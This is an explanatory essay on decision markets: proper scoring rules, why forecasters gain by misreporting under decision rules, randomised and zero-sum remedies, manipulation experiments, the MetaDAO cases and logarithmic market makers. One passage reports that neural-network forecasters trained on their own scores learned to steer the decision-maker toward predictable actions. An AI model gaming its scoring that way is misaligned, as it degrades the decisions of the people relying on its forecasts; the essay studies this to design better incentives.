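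Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can't raise their expected score by reporting something other than their true belief. Under a strictly proper rule, any other report lowers it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) lists the logarithmic rule among the most popular. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A report of 80% scores ln 0.8, or −0.223, after a good week and ln 0.2, or −1.609, after a bad one. A forecaster who believes the 80% has an expected score of −0.500 for reporting it, −0.526 for reporting 70% and −0.545 for reporting 90%. The company can add a constant to make the payments positive without changing which report is best.

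Hanson's market scoring rule extends this to many traders. The market always has a current forecast, and anyone who changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Since the trader can't change the old forecast, an honest report is still the best one. This holds for one trade at a time, but a trader who expects to trade again may mislead the others first and profit later from their mistakes, as Chen, Kash and colleagues note in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*.

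### The profit in a false report

In 2010 Othman and Sandholm studied what they called the max rule, where the decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast. As Chen and colleagues summarise the result for markets, no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best course for every trader under the max rule.

Suppose a company has a 70% chance of a good week if it approves a software change and an 80% chance if it holds the change back, so it should hold. The current prices are 20 cents for approving and 75 cents for holding. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the company takes the action with the higher price, however small the difference, and pays traders $10 per unit of logarithmic score. One trader knows both true chances.

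If the trader corrects both prices, the company holds the change and cancels the trades in the approve market. The trader then earns only the reward for moving the hold price from 75 to 80, which is 0.8 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.75) + 0.2 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.007 units (7 cents).

The trader can instead correct the approve price to 70 and push the hold price down to 69. The company then approves the change and cancels the trades in the hold market, so the trader loses nothing on the false report. The trader expects to earn 0.7 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.20) + 0.3 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.80), or about 0.583 units ($5.83), for correcting the approve price. That is more than eighty times the reward for honesty, and the company has taken the worse action. Paying more per unit doesn't help, because the honest and dishonest rewards grow in proportion.

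Competition gives some protection. A second informed trader could move the hold price from 69 back to 80 and expect to earn 31 cents. The company would then hold the change, and the first trader would lose about 24 cents for the false report. But the possible gain from lying is so much larger than the loss that lying still has the higher expected reward unless a correction is more than about 95% likely. A time-weighted average price helps a little, since the trader must keep the false price in place for much of the window, which gives others time to notice it.

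A trader in a market, who is scored on the improvement over an earlier price, prefers the action whose current price is most wrong. A lone forecaster who receives the whole score prefers the action whose result is easiest to predict, and has a reason to lie to get it chosen. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats Othman and Sandholm's example of two actions with a 50% and a 25% chance of success. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first, and the expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If the forecaster claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second. Its result is easier to predict because it will probably fail, so the expected score rises to −0.562.

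### Giving every action a chance

Both temptations exist because the decision determines which forecasts count. Chen and colleagues remove them by randomising the decision and adjusting the payments to match. When trading closes, a published formula uses the final prices to give each action a probability, say 99% for the action the prices favour and 1% for the other. A computer picks an action at random using these probabilities, and the company carries it out. Once the outcome is known, the company divides each trader's score in the market for that action by the action's probability.

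The division exactly offsets the chance that a forecast won't count. If the company approves with probability 1%, it multiplies the approve scores by 100, so a trader expects 0.01 × 100 = 1 times the ordinary score. At 99%, the result is the same, since 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1. The trader can still change the decision but no longer gains by it. In the example, correcting both prices now earns 0.007 + 0.583 = 0.590 units on average, whichever action the prices favour. Pushing the hold price down to 69 lowers that to 0.559, because the hold report counts in full.

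The weighting also removes selection bias. In Dynomight's trick coin example, refunds let buyers overpay for coin B. If the organiser instead tosses a discredited coin 1% of the time and multiplies the result by 100, buyers expect to bear the full loss, so a contract on coin B is worth 59 cents again.

Chen and colleagues prove that a strictly proper decision market must give every action some chance of being chosen. As in Dynomight's proof about refunded contracts, two traders who disagree only about an action the company will never take expect the same payment for any given report, so no scoring rule can give both a strict reason to be honest.

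Scores can leave a trader in debt, which makes them awkward to use. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design contracts that also reward honest forecasts. If the company approves with a probability of 1%, an approve contract pays $100 if the company approves and the week is good, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks a good week has a 70% chance after approval values the contract at 0.01 × 0.7 × $100 = 70 cents. The trader can lose no more than the purchase price, but there is no refund, so the trader loses it 993 times in 1,000. These contracts have the same expected profit as the scores but distribute it differently across outcomes, and they depend on the same lottery.

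### What the lottery costs

At the company with 200 changes a day, a 1% lottery reverses the market's choice about twice a day. If prices favour approving 150 of the changes, the company will hold back about three good changes every two days. It will also release about one change every two days, or 180 a year, that traders consider harmful.

Those reversals carry nearly all the risk for traders too. In the example, the prices favour holding the change, so the company holds it 99 times out of 100, and the honest trader gains 65 cents or loses $2.25. In the remaining case, the company approves the change, and the trader receives $1,253 after a good week or owes $981 after a bad one. The average profit is $5.90. The proofs assume risk-neutral traders, who care only about that average. A cautious person would probably not trade, although an owner of many AI traders could spread the risk over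 thousands of changes.

In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated programs that each had part of the information and learned from weighted scores to solve a repeated choice problem. Luck in the scores could average out over many rounds, and bad choices had no consequences outside the simulation.

The company, as the market's sponsor, must also be prepared for large payments. If an approve market opens at 94 cents and pays $10 per unit, the company can lose at most about $28 under ordinary scoring. With a 1% chance of approval, that maximum rises to about $2,800. Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of the least likely action approaches zero.

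They also explain how to fit the lottery to a budget. When trading closes, the company works out the most it could owe in each market before the weighting and divides this by its budget. The result is the lowest probability it can give that action without risking going over budget. Suppose the budget is $500 and traders have lowered the approve price from 94 cents to 60. The company could owe $19 before the weighting if the week goes badly, so it must approve with a probability of at least 3.8%. If traders lower the price to 20 cents, the minimum rises to 5.2%. On a fixed budget, the more strongly traders bet against a change, the higher its minimum chance of release must be.

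A promise to follow such a lottery is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two developers who must sometimes hire the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". Software can follow a published lottery more reliably than a manager, but somebody at the company can still switch it off when the lottery picks a dangerous change. If traders expect that, their bets in the approve market no longer count for dangerous changes, and they again have a reason to lie.

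Two papers from 2026 suggest that decision-makers will prefer a sharp threshold. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, which studies scored reports, the approval rule that serves the decision-maker best also destroys the forecaster's incentive to be honest. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* finds that, within a class of rules that don't use randomness, the decision-maker's best choice is a sharp threshold, which creates this incentive problem.

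Random choice is easier to accept when a bad draw only wastes time and money. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in which people bet on whether published social science findings would hold up if somebody repeated the study. DARPA, the US defence research agency, planned to cover about 3,000 papers, but only about 250 studies would be repeated. Traders who could influence the selection might have steered it towards the studies where they had the most to gain, so the project included a decision market with a random selection rule. The choice of which study to repeat doesn't change whether the original finding is true, whereas releasing the wrong software change can bring down a live system.

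### A lottery that only holds changes back

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a more limited lottery, in which a decision market randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, but never accepts one it would otherwise reject. At 150 approvals a day, this would hold back seven or eight good changes, which their proposers could submit again. Hanson expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but accepts that estimates of what happens with one may still be biased.

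Suppose the company adds the weighting from Chen and colleagues and multiplies hold scores by 20 whenever the prices favoured approval but the lottery held the change back. Every change has some chance of being held, so a trader expects the full hold score whichever action the prices favour. This stops one kind of manipulation, where a trader blocks a good change to profit in the hold market.

Approve trades still count only when the prices favour approval, so a trader can still profit by getting a bad change approved. In the example with true chances of 70% and 80%, pushing the hold price down to 69 now costs the trader something under the one-sided lottery. But the trader can leave the hold price at 75 and raise the approve price to 76, six points above what the trader believes. This earns 0.573 units, compared with 0.007 for honest trading.

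| Closing prices the trader sets | No lottery | 1% chance for the less favoured action | 5% random rejection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 70, hold 80 (honest) | 0.007 | 0.590 | 0.007 |
| Approve 70, hold 69 | 0.583 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| Approve 76, hold 75 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

*Expected reward in units of logarithmic score, with scores divided by each action's probability where there is a lottery.*

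A lottery that only holds changes back is therefore not enough, because it still allows manipulation that favours releasing bad changes. To prevent this, the company would also have to release some changes that the market rejects. It could limit the damage by releasing them to one server in a hundred, but the approve scores would then partly depend on how a change behaves on one server, which may reveal little about its effect on the whole system.

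### Paying without a lottery

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) calls the conflict between honest scoring and automatic decisions "a known boundary". The paper lists ways around this conflict, including random choice, payments that compensate experts for their own interest in the decision, and scoring forecasts against something other than the final outcome.

The last of these is called proxy forecasting. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a version in which the decision-maker has a private signal about the actions and traders forecast that signal. A software company might test each option, keep the results secret until trading closes, and pay traders for predicting them. The company can score every forecast whichever option it chooses, so it can always choose the best one.

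This design assumes that the private signal is as informative as each trader's own signal, and that all the signals are independent given the true outcome. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each signal is right two times out of three. A trader who puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% should then put the chance of a favourable signal at 60%, and one who believes the chance of a good outcome is 70% should forecast 56.7%. A ten-point difference in belief shrinks to about three points in the forecast, so small forecasting errors matter more. After training, the simulated agents did about as well as a calculation that used all their information at once. But if the company's test cannot detect a certain kind of failure, a trader who foresees that failure earns nothing by reporting it.

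If the company has no signal of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one adviser a share of the profit and using the adviser's signal, or asking two people for their signals and rewarding them for agreeing. In both cases the people who supply the signal must not collude with the traders.

The company could also pay an expert a share of the result and follow the expert's advice. An expert who receives a dollar for every good week will recommend an action with an 80% chance of a good week over one with a 70% chance. But the payment doesn't depend on the numbers in the forecast, so an expert who reports 99% and 1% earns as much as one who reports 80% and 70%. The company therefore learns which action is better but not by how much. The payment also has to reflect everything the company cares about. Wang and Pfeiffer say it is an open question how to pay several experts who give conflicting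 advice.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adds a small accuracy bonus to this payment. The bonus must be too small to make a worse action attractive, so the company has to know the smallest difference in value between any two actions. If that difference is ten points in the chance of a good week, the bonus can be almost ten cents per dollar at stake. If most software changes alter that chance by less than a point, the bonus has to stay below one cent. The bonus also covers only the forecast for the action taken, because nobody can check the other forecast.

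Their second method deals with the lone forecaster's preference for predictable actions. When a forecaster reports *f* and the true chance is *p*, the average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *f*)². The first term is luck that no forecaster can remove, and it is smaller for predictable actions. Boeken and colleagues estimate this term from repeated trials and subtract it, so that only the forecaster's error counts. The estimate needs at least two observations of an action under the same forecast, but a company normally releases a change to its live system only once.

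Subtracting luck doesn't solve the problem in a market that pays for improvements on earlier prices. In the example, the approve price is 50 points from the truth and the hold price is five points away. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.0025, so the trader can still earn a hundred times as much by getting the change approved.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson scores two or more forecasters against each other, which removes the incentive a lone forecaster has to steer the decision. Each gives a forecast for every action. The decision-maker takes the action with the most favourable single forecast, then pays each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. An easily predicted action raises everyone's score equally, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering towards it.

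Suppose two forecasters both know that a good outcome is 80% likely if the company holds a change and 70% likely if it approves it. If both report honestly, the company holds the change and each scores zero. If one claims 90% for approving, the company approves and scores that forecast against the other's 70%. The liar loses 0.154 units on average, and the honest forecaster gains the same amount. If one reports 60% for holding, the company still holds because of the other's 80%, and the liar loses 0.092 units on average.

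Hudson proves that the decision-maker then gets the best action without a lottery in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where no forecaster can gain by changing their own report. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. The guarantee is weaker for actions not taken, because a forecaster gains nothing by lying about them but may also lose nothing. To make forecasters lose by lying about those too, the decision-maker can add a lottery among the actions it is willing to take, leaving out any that would be catastrophic.

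Hudson tested the method with small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained on their own scores learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and results both kept improving. But the simulated decision-maker chose partly at random, favouring better actions, so the main experiments did not test a rule that always takes the best action.

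The proofs also assume that all forecasters have the same information. Suppose one forecaster knows the true chances while the other reports 75% for holding and 20% for approving. The zero-sum score is then the same as the reward in the earlier market example, so the informed forecaster earns 0.007 units by being honest and 0.573 by reporting 76% for approving. Hudson leaves differing information as a question for further theory, and considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from one model. In the experiments, the method still worked when random changes inside a network made its two forecasts differ. But the assumption fails when companies use markets to combine what different people know, which is largely why they use them.

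*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) keeps the assumption of shared beliefs and studies what honest forecasts can leave out. In its example, a company deciding whether to replace a software system values exceeding its target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. Under the full forecast, keeping the old system is worth 7.60 and replacing it is worth 7.45. If the forecast combines the two failures and the company treats them as equally likely, keeping the old system seems to be worth 7.10 and replacing it 7.83. The company then makes the wrong choice because the new system's failures are mostly major, even though every probability in the forecast is correct.

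To prevent this, one forecaster chooses how to group the outcomes, and a second may split the groups further. If the split changes the decision, the second forecaster wins a reward at the first one's expense. So the first forecaster combines outcomes only when separating them wouldn't change the company's decision.

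## What it costs an interested trader to buy a decision

Even with careful payment rules, a supplier that earns $10,000 when a company installs its product can lose $5,000 in the market to secure that decision and still profit. Other traders may protect the company by betting against the supplier until its loss exceeds $10,000. Whether they do depends on how much money they have, how long the market stays open and how sure they are that the price is wrong.

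### The case for welcoming manipulators

Suppose an ordinary contract, without refunds, is worth 60 cents on the best available evidence. A manipulator wants the public to see a price of 70 cents and offers to buy any number of contracts at that price. Anyone who sells to the manipulator expects to gain ten cents a contract, and the manipulator expects to lose the same amount. The potential profit gives people a reason to research the contract, even if they wouldn't have done so for a one-cent error. They sell, and the price falls back. Because of their research, the final price may be more accurate than if nobody had pushed it. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea made this argument in their 2009 paper *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*.

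On this view, a manipulator's losses pay for other people's research. The argument holds only if informed traders have enough spare money to take the other side of everything the manipulator buys, and enough time to do so before anyone acts on the price. They must also be confident that the price is wrong, because a jump from 60 to 70 could instead mean that somebody has heard good news.

According to Helius, Hanson argues that even someone as rich as Bill Gates has only a fraction of the market's capital, so other traders can correct a price that Gates has moved. That is reasonable for a market in national welfare, which any investor in the world might join, but much less reassuring for a market in one company's retry code, where a supplier could easily have more money at hand than all the other traders combined.

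### Tests in laboratories and betting markets

In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a reason to distort the price. Prices stayed as accurate as before, because the other traders allowed for the bias when choosing which offers to accept. But in a 2013 experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter, well-funded manipulators could mislead people who relied on the price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, point out that laboratory traders are typically undergraduates betting on abstract matters such as the number of balls in an urn. A laboratory can also run only a few markets, so the effect of manipulation is hard to separate from chance.

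In an earlier test with real bets, the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seems to have disappeared within about 20 minutes. Races are frequent and similar, so regular bettors may have broadly agreed on the right odds, which would make a false price easy to recognise. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election. They also studied politicians in the early twentieth century who bet on themselves to look more popular, and other researchers examined an attempt to move a market on Berlin's 1999 state election. The two historical cases show that people try to manipulate markets, but not how well it worked, because nobody knows what the price would have been without the attempt. In a 2004 review, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz nevertheless concluded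 that manipulation had little visible effect on prices "except during a short transition phase".

To provide the missing comparison, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money betting site, to three groups. They bought "yes" contracts in one group until the price rose five percentage points, bought "no" contracts in another until it fell five points, and made no bets in the third. They placed the bets between December 2023 and April 2024, recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and checked them again after 60 days.

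The bets opened a ten-point gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of the push in two months. Recovery was faster in some kinds of market than in others.

| Kind of market | Share of the push undone after a week | Share undone in the other markets |
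|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

*Results from the main experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi. Only the difference in the first row passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance.*

These markets were very small. Manifold sold its currency at 100 units to the dollar, and the experiment left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units to move by five points, so each distortion cost $2 at most. The average market had 27 traders and about 25 cents of trading in the previous day. A false price stays false until somebody notices it and trades against it, so in a market nobody is watching it can last indefinitely.

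Manifold users could only give their winnings to charity at the time, which might have made them less eager to correct a price. So Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test from December 2024 in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. On each of the six days for which they had complete data, prices were higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. Real money doesn't seem to have made much difference. Among markets with some trading the day before, traders undid 43% of the push within the period, compared with 51% in similar markets in the play-money experiment.

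A simulation by the same researchers suggests why traders only partly correct a manipulated price. Eleven traders have equal wealth and beliefs spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the price settles at 50 cents. An outsider then pushes it to 55 cents. The traders respond by selling, but they dislike risk, and each stops when a larger bet would be too risky for them, so the price recovers only about 40% of the way. If traders treat the market price as the best available estimate and adopt it as their own belief, the price doesn't recover. If they all start out firmly believing 50%, the price is hard to move. Correction therefore depends on the third condition of the argument, confidence that the price is wrong, as much as on money.

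Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because they pushed each market only once and a real manipulator would keep buying. They also suspect that small pushes last longer because they look plausible. Both points increase the risk for the AI company, which approves a change on a margin of only two cents. If a supplier raises the approve price by five cents and traders undo a quarter of that, 3.75 cents remain, nearly twice what the supplier needs.

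### How much of the market's money a manipulator needs

Results from an Oxford computer model are more favourable. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the others. The whale always values the contract ten points too high. The researchers varied the whale's share of the market's money and ran 100 simulations for each share. The whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error. Well-informed traders also made larger profits when a whale was present, which is consistent with the argument for welcoming manipulators.

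The 40% figure follows from how the model sets the price. Each trader's order is proportional to their money times the difference between their belief and the price, so buying and selling balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by money. If the whale has 40% of the money and puts the probability at 60%, while everyone else puts it at the true 50%, the price settles at 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54 cents. The price error is the whale's share of the money times the whale's own error, here 40% of ten points.

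But this whale sincerely believes the chance is 60% and bets accordingly. As Smart and colleagues acknowledge, the whale in their model gains nothing outside the market from the price. An interested trader can bet as though the chance were 100%, whatever they believe. The error is then 50 points instead of ten, so by the same relation the trader needs only 8% of the money to distort the price by four points. The 40% threshold applies to a stubborn optimist and is far too high for somebody trying to buy a decision.

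The other traders' habits affect how long the distortion lasts. When a whale held 30% of the money, a moderate tendency among the others to follow the market price had little effect on the recovery. When they relied on the price alone, it swung back and forth and recovered more slowly. The distortion also lasted longer when traders were slow to revise their opinions.

Smart and colleagues favour limits on how much one person can trade. They note that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from sites that had such limits, including PredictIt, which capped positions at $3,500. Some newer sites allow positions worth millions. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. Polymarket's users trade under pseudonyms, so they could easily evade a limit by opening more accounts. A limit would be easier to enforce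 in a company's internal market, because the company can find out who owns each account.

### Why a failed push costs so little

All of these experiments and models concern ordinary prediction markets, where a manipulator loses money whether or not anyone believes the false price. In a conditional market, a trader who bids up the approve price gets a refund if the company holds the change anyway, so the manipulation costs money only when it works.

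*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives the example of a proposal that pays its proposer $1 million for consulting. The organisation's token trades at $1.00 in the FAIL market, and informed traders think it would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passes. To clear the 2% margin, the proposer has to buy every PASS token offered at $1.02, and loses four cents on each if the proposal passes. Other traders would have to sell the proposer 25 million tokens ($1,000,000 ÷ $0.04) to wipe out the gain from the payment.

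Owners would have to sell 25 million tokens at $1.02 each, or $25.5 million worth, to prevent a $1 million payment. If the payment accounts for the whole 2% drop in value, the organisation is worth $50 million, and the owners of half its tokens would have to sell. In general, if a payment takes a fraction *t* of the organisation's value and the passing margin is *h*, the share of all tokens that must be sold is *t* ÷ (*t* + *h*). For a payment of 0.2% and a margin of 2%, that share is about 9%. Without a margin it is 100%, whatever the size of the payment. The margin therefore makes small thefts expensive as well as screening out noise.

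Many owners will not sell even if they think the consulting payment is a waste. Selling gets them $1.02 per token if the proposal passes, so someone who expects the token to reach $1.50 will keep it. If the market lets people sell tokens they don't own, more opponents can sell, but they take a risk because the proposer may know something good that they don't. According to the forum post, the method works best for mildly harmful proposals, since a very harmful one would give far more people a reason to sell.

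The proposer's main difficulty is capital. Buying 10 million tokens takes $10.2 million in cash, for a scheme that would earn $600,000 after the trading loss. If the proposal passes, the proposer also ends up with 10 million tokens to resell, and selling that many may push the price down further. This rules out most people, but not a wealthy investor or someone who already manages a large fund.

The refund makes repeated attempts worthwhile for anyone who has the money. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds, and a successful one costs $400,000 in trading losses. The average profit is 0.1 × ($1,000,000 − $400,000) = $60,000 per attempt, before the cost of submitting the proposal and tying up the cash. In an ordinary market that a manager merely consulted, the proposer would lose the $400,000 on every attempt, for an average loss of $300,000.

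The refund also weakens the reward for correcting the price. Traders who sell PASS tokens at four cents above their value, and expect to defeat the proposal nine times out of ten, earn on average only 0.4 cents per token because they earn nothing when the proposal is blocked. A manipulator's losses in the PASS market therefore go to informed traders only when those traders have failed to stop the manipulation. They still have a small reason to sell, since they won't lose by selling at too high a price if they are right about the value, but the expected profit pays for very little research.

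The proposer could also push the FAIL price down, losing money only if the proposal is rejected. In that case, opponents who bought the underpriced FAIL tokens profit. The original argument for welcoming manipulators is therefore stronger in the FAIL market, but the risk of a loss will not deter a proposer who is confident of winning.

### Ben Hawkins and MetaDAO

MetaDAO has faced at least one serious attempt at manipulation. One of its founders, known as Proph3t, described it in a podcast summarised in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*. An investor named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of META tokens from the treasury at less than the market price. He then used $250,000 to try to get the proposal through, much of it to buy META in the PASS market. This was a large sum for MetaDAO, whose markets had volumes of $100,000 to $500,000 each. In some bids he offered twice META's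 current price, conditional on the proposal passing. Other traders sold to him, and the proposal failed.

A seller who owned one META could split it into a PASS token and a FAIL token, sell the PASS token to Hawkins at double its value, and buy two PASS tokens after the price came down. If the proposal passed, the seller would have two META. If it failed, the FAIL token would turn back into one META, so the seller would lose nothing.

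Because the proposal failed, the people who defeated Hawkins earned nothing from their PASS trades, and he recovered what he had put into that market, under the rules in MetaDAO's early guide for newcomers. He committed $250,000 but probably lost much less. He could have lost money on trades in the FAIL market, but Proph3t doesn't say how much Hawkins traded there.

*Proposal 8*, a written offer by Hawkins and 0xNallok from around the same time, has different terms. Hawkins would buy up to 500 META for $100,000 in February 2024, when the token traded at about $696. He would pay $200 per token or the average PASS price, whichever was higher. With a PASS average of $700, he would receive about 143 META. If he pushed the average to $1,400 to get the offer accepted, he would receive only about 71. An organisation could require a price clause like this in any sale of its tokens, so that a buyer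 who pushed up the PASS price would pay more for each token. The $100,000 doesn't match the $50,000 in Proph3t's account, so the contested offer may be the earlier Proposal 6, which *Proposal 8* lists among its references.

Hawkins's defeat is evidence that traders will oppose a large and obvious distortion if they have time. MetaDAO's markets stayed open for five days at the time, and nobody could seriously believe that selling $50,000 of tokens at a discount would double the organisation's value. A bid only slightly above the 5% passing margin would have been harder to recognise as false. Successful attempts may look like ordinary approvals, so failures are probably overrepresented among the known cases. Proph3t also had an interest in presenting the system as secure. The attempt took place in an order book, where traders post their own bids and offers. MetaDAO later replaced the order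 book with an automated market maker. The security firm Neodyme reviewed the market maker's code in spring 2024 in its *Security Peer Review*.

MetaDAO's traders have also turned down a much larger discount. According to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*, two venture capital firms wanted to buy $6 million of META at 30% to 40% below the market price, a discount worth roughly $2.6 million to $4 million. The rejection is a good sign for the market's judgement, but it is evidence of resistance to manipulation only if the firms tried to move the price.

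### Optional promises, vague proposals and threats

A proposer can sometimes limit the cost of pushing up the price by promising useful work. In another example from the gatekeeper post, someone asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost $180,000 to deliver. If the proposer doesn't intend to deliver, holding up the PASS price costs three cents a token. As long as other traders sell fewer than 6 million tokens, the loss is less than the cost of the work, so the proposer does better to take the payment and not deliver. If they sell more, the proposer does better to deliver, which makes the tokens worth what the proposer paid and avoids the trading loss. Either way, the proposer spends at most $180,000. The organisation gets the partnership only if traders who doubt it will be delivered sell more than 6 million tokens.

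Vague proposals discourage opponents from trading. Suppose a proposer requests $750,000 for a trading arrangement whose details are confidential, and holds the PASS price at $1.02. A sceptic thinks the token is worth 99.4 cents if the arrangement is as bad as it looks, but $1.08 if the hidden details are good. Selling a million tokens gains $26,000 in the first case and loses $60,000 in the second, so the sceptic loses money on average if the chance of good details is above about 30%. At 40%, the average loss is $8,400, and the sceptic stays out despite thinking the proposal is probably bad. Honest proposers may also hide good details so that they can buy tokens cheaply before announcing them, so traders can't treat secrecy as a sure sign of a bad deal. The post's remedy is to reject incomplete proposals before trading starts, which requires someone to judge them.

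A threat can get a proposal passed by making rejection worse. Suppose a company that supplies trading services to the organisation asks for a $500,000 renewal that is worth only $100,000, and says it will withdraw its services if the proposal fails. The overpayment lowers the fair PASS price to 99 cents, but the threat lowers the FAIL price to 96.5 cents. The proposal needs a PASS price of 96.5 × 1.02 = 98.4 cents, so it passes with both prices correct and no manipulation. The organisation would be better off with a reputation for never giving in to threats, but the market compares only the outcomes of passing and rejecting this proposal.

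In the discussion under the post, the holder of Kleros's token replies that traders would take the precedent into account. The holder quotes the economist David Friedman, who argued that paying even a small tribute gives up the only natural stopping point, so the payer can expect larger demands. If traders marked PASS down by a further 5% for this reason, it would fall to about 94 cents and the threat would fail. In the $1 million example, the 5% to 10% discount the holder describes would raise the proposer's loss to between 7 and 12 cents a token, so 8 to 14 million tokens of selling would make the scheme unprofitable.

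The post's author replies that the organisation would still have a stopping point, because the next proposal must beat the same 2% margin. A successful extraction might attract more attackers, but it might also make defenders more alert. The author accepts that the discount works better against threats than against the $1 million scheme, where many owners would keep their tokens even if they expected some lasting harm. Even so, with PASS at 94 cents, a threat that pushed FAIL below about 92 cents would succeed. Software companies face a milder version of such a threat whenever a supplier announces that it will stop supporting an old product. Traders would have no reliable way to tell a threat from an ordinary business decision.

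### The price of a single software change

The sums are far lower in the AI company's small markets. Suppose a change makes no difference, so the chance of a good week is 94% whether the company approves the change or holds it back. A supplier who will earn $10,000 if the company approves offers to buy approve contracts at 96 cents, two cents above their value, and keeps the offer open for the whole hour so that the average price also reaches 96 cents.

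Anyone who bets against the supplier at this price risks four cents per contract to win 96, and gains two cents on average. To make the supplier lose $10,000 on average, opponents would have to sell 500,000 contracts and put up $20,000. But Vitalik Buterin hoped that AI traders could make markets useful with only $10 of volume. Opponents with $10 can sell 250 contracts. The supplier needs $240 to buy them and loses $5 on average, in return for a decision worth $10,000.

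Pushing down the hold price costs even less. The supplier offers to sell hold contracts at 92 cents and risks only eight cents on each, while every opponent who buys one has to put up 92. The opponents' $10 runs out after about 11 contracts, for which the supplier has put up 87 cents. The company then approves the change and refunds the supplier's 87 cents. Good weeks are common, and betting against a likely event takes little money per contract, so each dollar from the supplier can offset $11.50 from people trying to correct the hold price.

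A limit on individual positions would do little here, since even a $5 limit would allow the 87-cent trade. The company could instead require the approve price to rise above its opening level of 94 cents, so that pushing down the hold price would not be enough on its own. But that rule would also block an urgent security fix if releasing it kept the chance of a good week at 94% and holding it back lowered the chance to 85%. The remaining obstacle for the supplier is the automated market maker, which takes the other side of every trade. The company can make the market maker's prices as expensive to move as it is willing to fund.

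## How much money and time a reliable price needs

The AI company releases a change when the approve price is two cents above the hold price, so the supplier's chances of gaming the decision depend on how much money it takes to move a price by two cents. A market's liquidity is the amount of money needed to move its price by a given amount. When traders post their own offers, those offers provide the liquidity, so a market that nobody visits has almost none. An automated market maker provides liquidity using money from the sponsor, here the AI company, which has to decide how much to spend on a reliable price.

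### A market maker with a limited loss

Most such programs use Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which pays traders according to how much they improve the forecast's logarithmic score. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) called it the de facto standard and listed Microsoft and Yahoo! among its users. The rule also suits conditional markets, where somebody may bet on what will happen if the company approves a change. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) reports that it is the only market scoring rule under which such a bet leaves the estimated chance of approval unchanged.

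In practice the program sells "yes" and "no" contracts that pay $1 each if they turn out right. It keeps count of the number of yes contracts sold, *y*, and the number of no contracts sold, *n*. A cost function then tells it what to charge:

*C*(*y*, *n*) = *b* × ln(exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and *b* is a dollar amount that the sponsor chooses before trading starts. A trader pays the value of *C* after the purchase minus its value before. The price of the next small fraction of a yes contract is

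*p* = exp(*y*/*b*) ÷ (exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*))

Suppose *b* is $100 and nobody has traded yet. Both counts are zero, the price is 50 cents, and *C* is 100 × ln 2, or $69.31. A trader who wants to move the price to 80 cents has to buy 139 yes contracts, which raises *C* to $160.94. The trader pays the difference, about $92, or 66 cents a contract. If the true probability is 50%, the contracts are worth $69 on average and the trader loses $22. If it is 80%, they are worth $111 on average and the trader gains $19.

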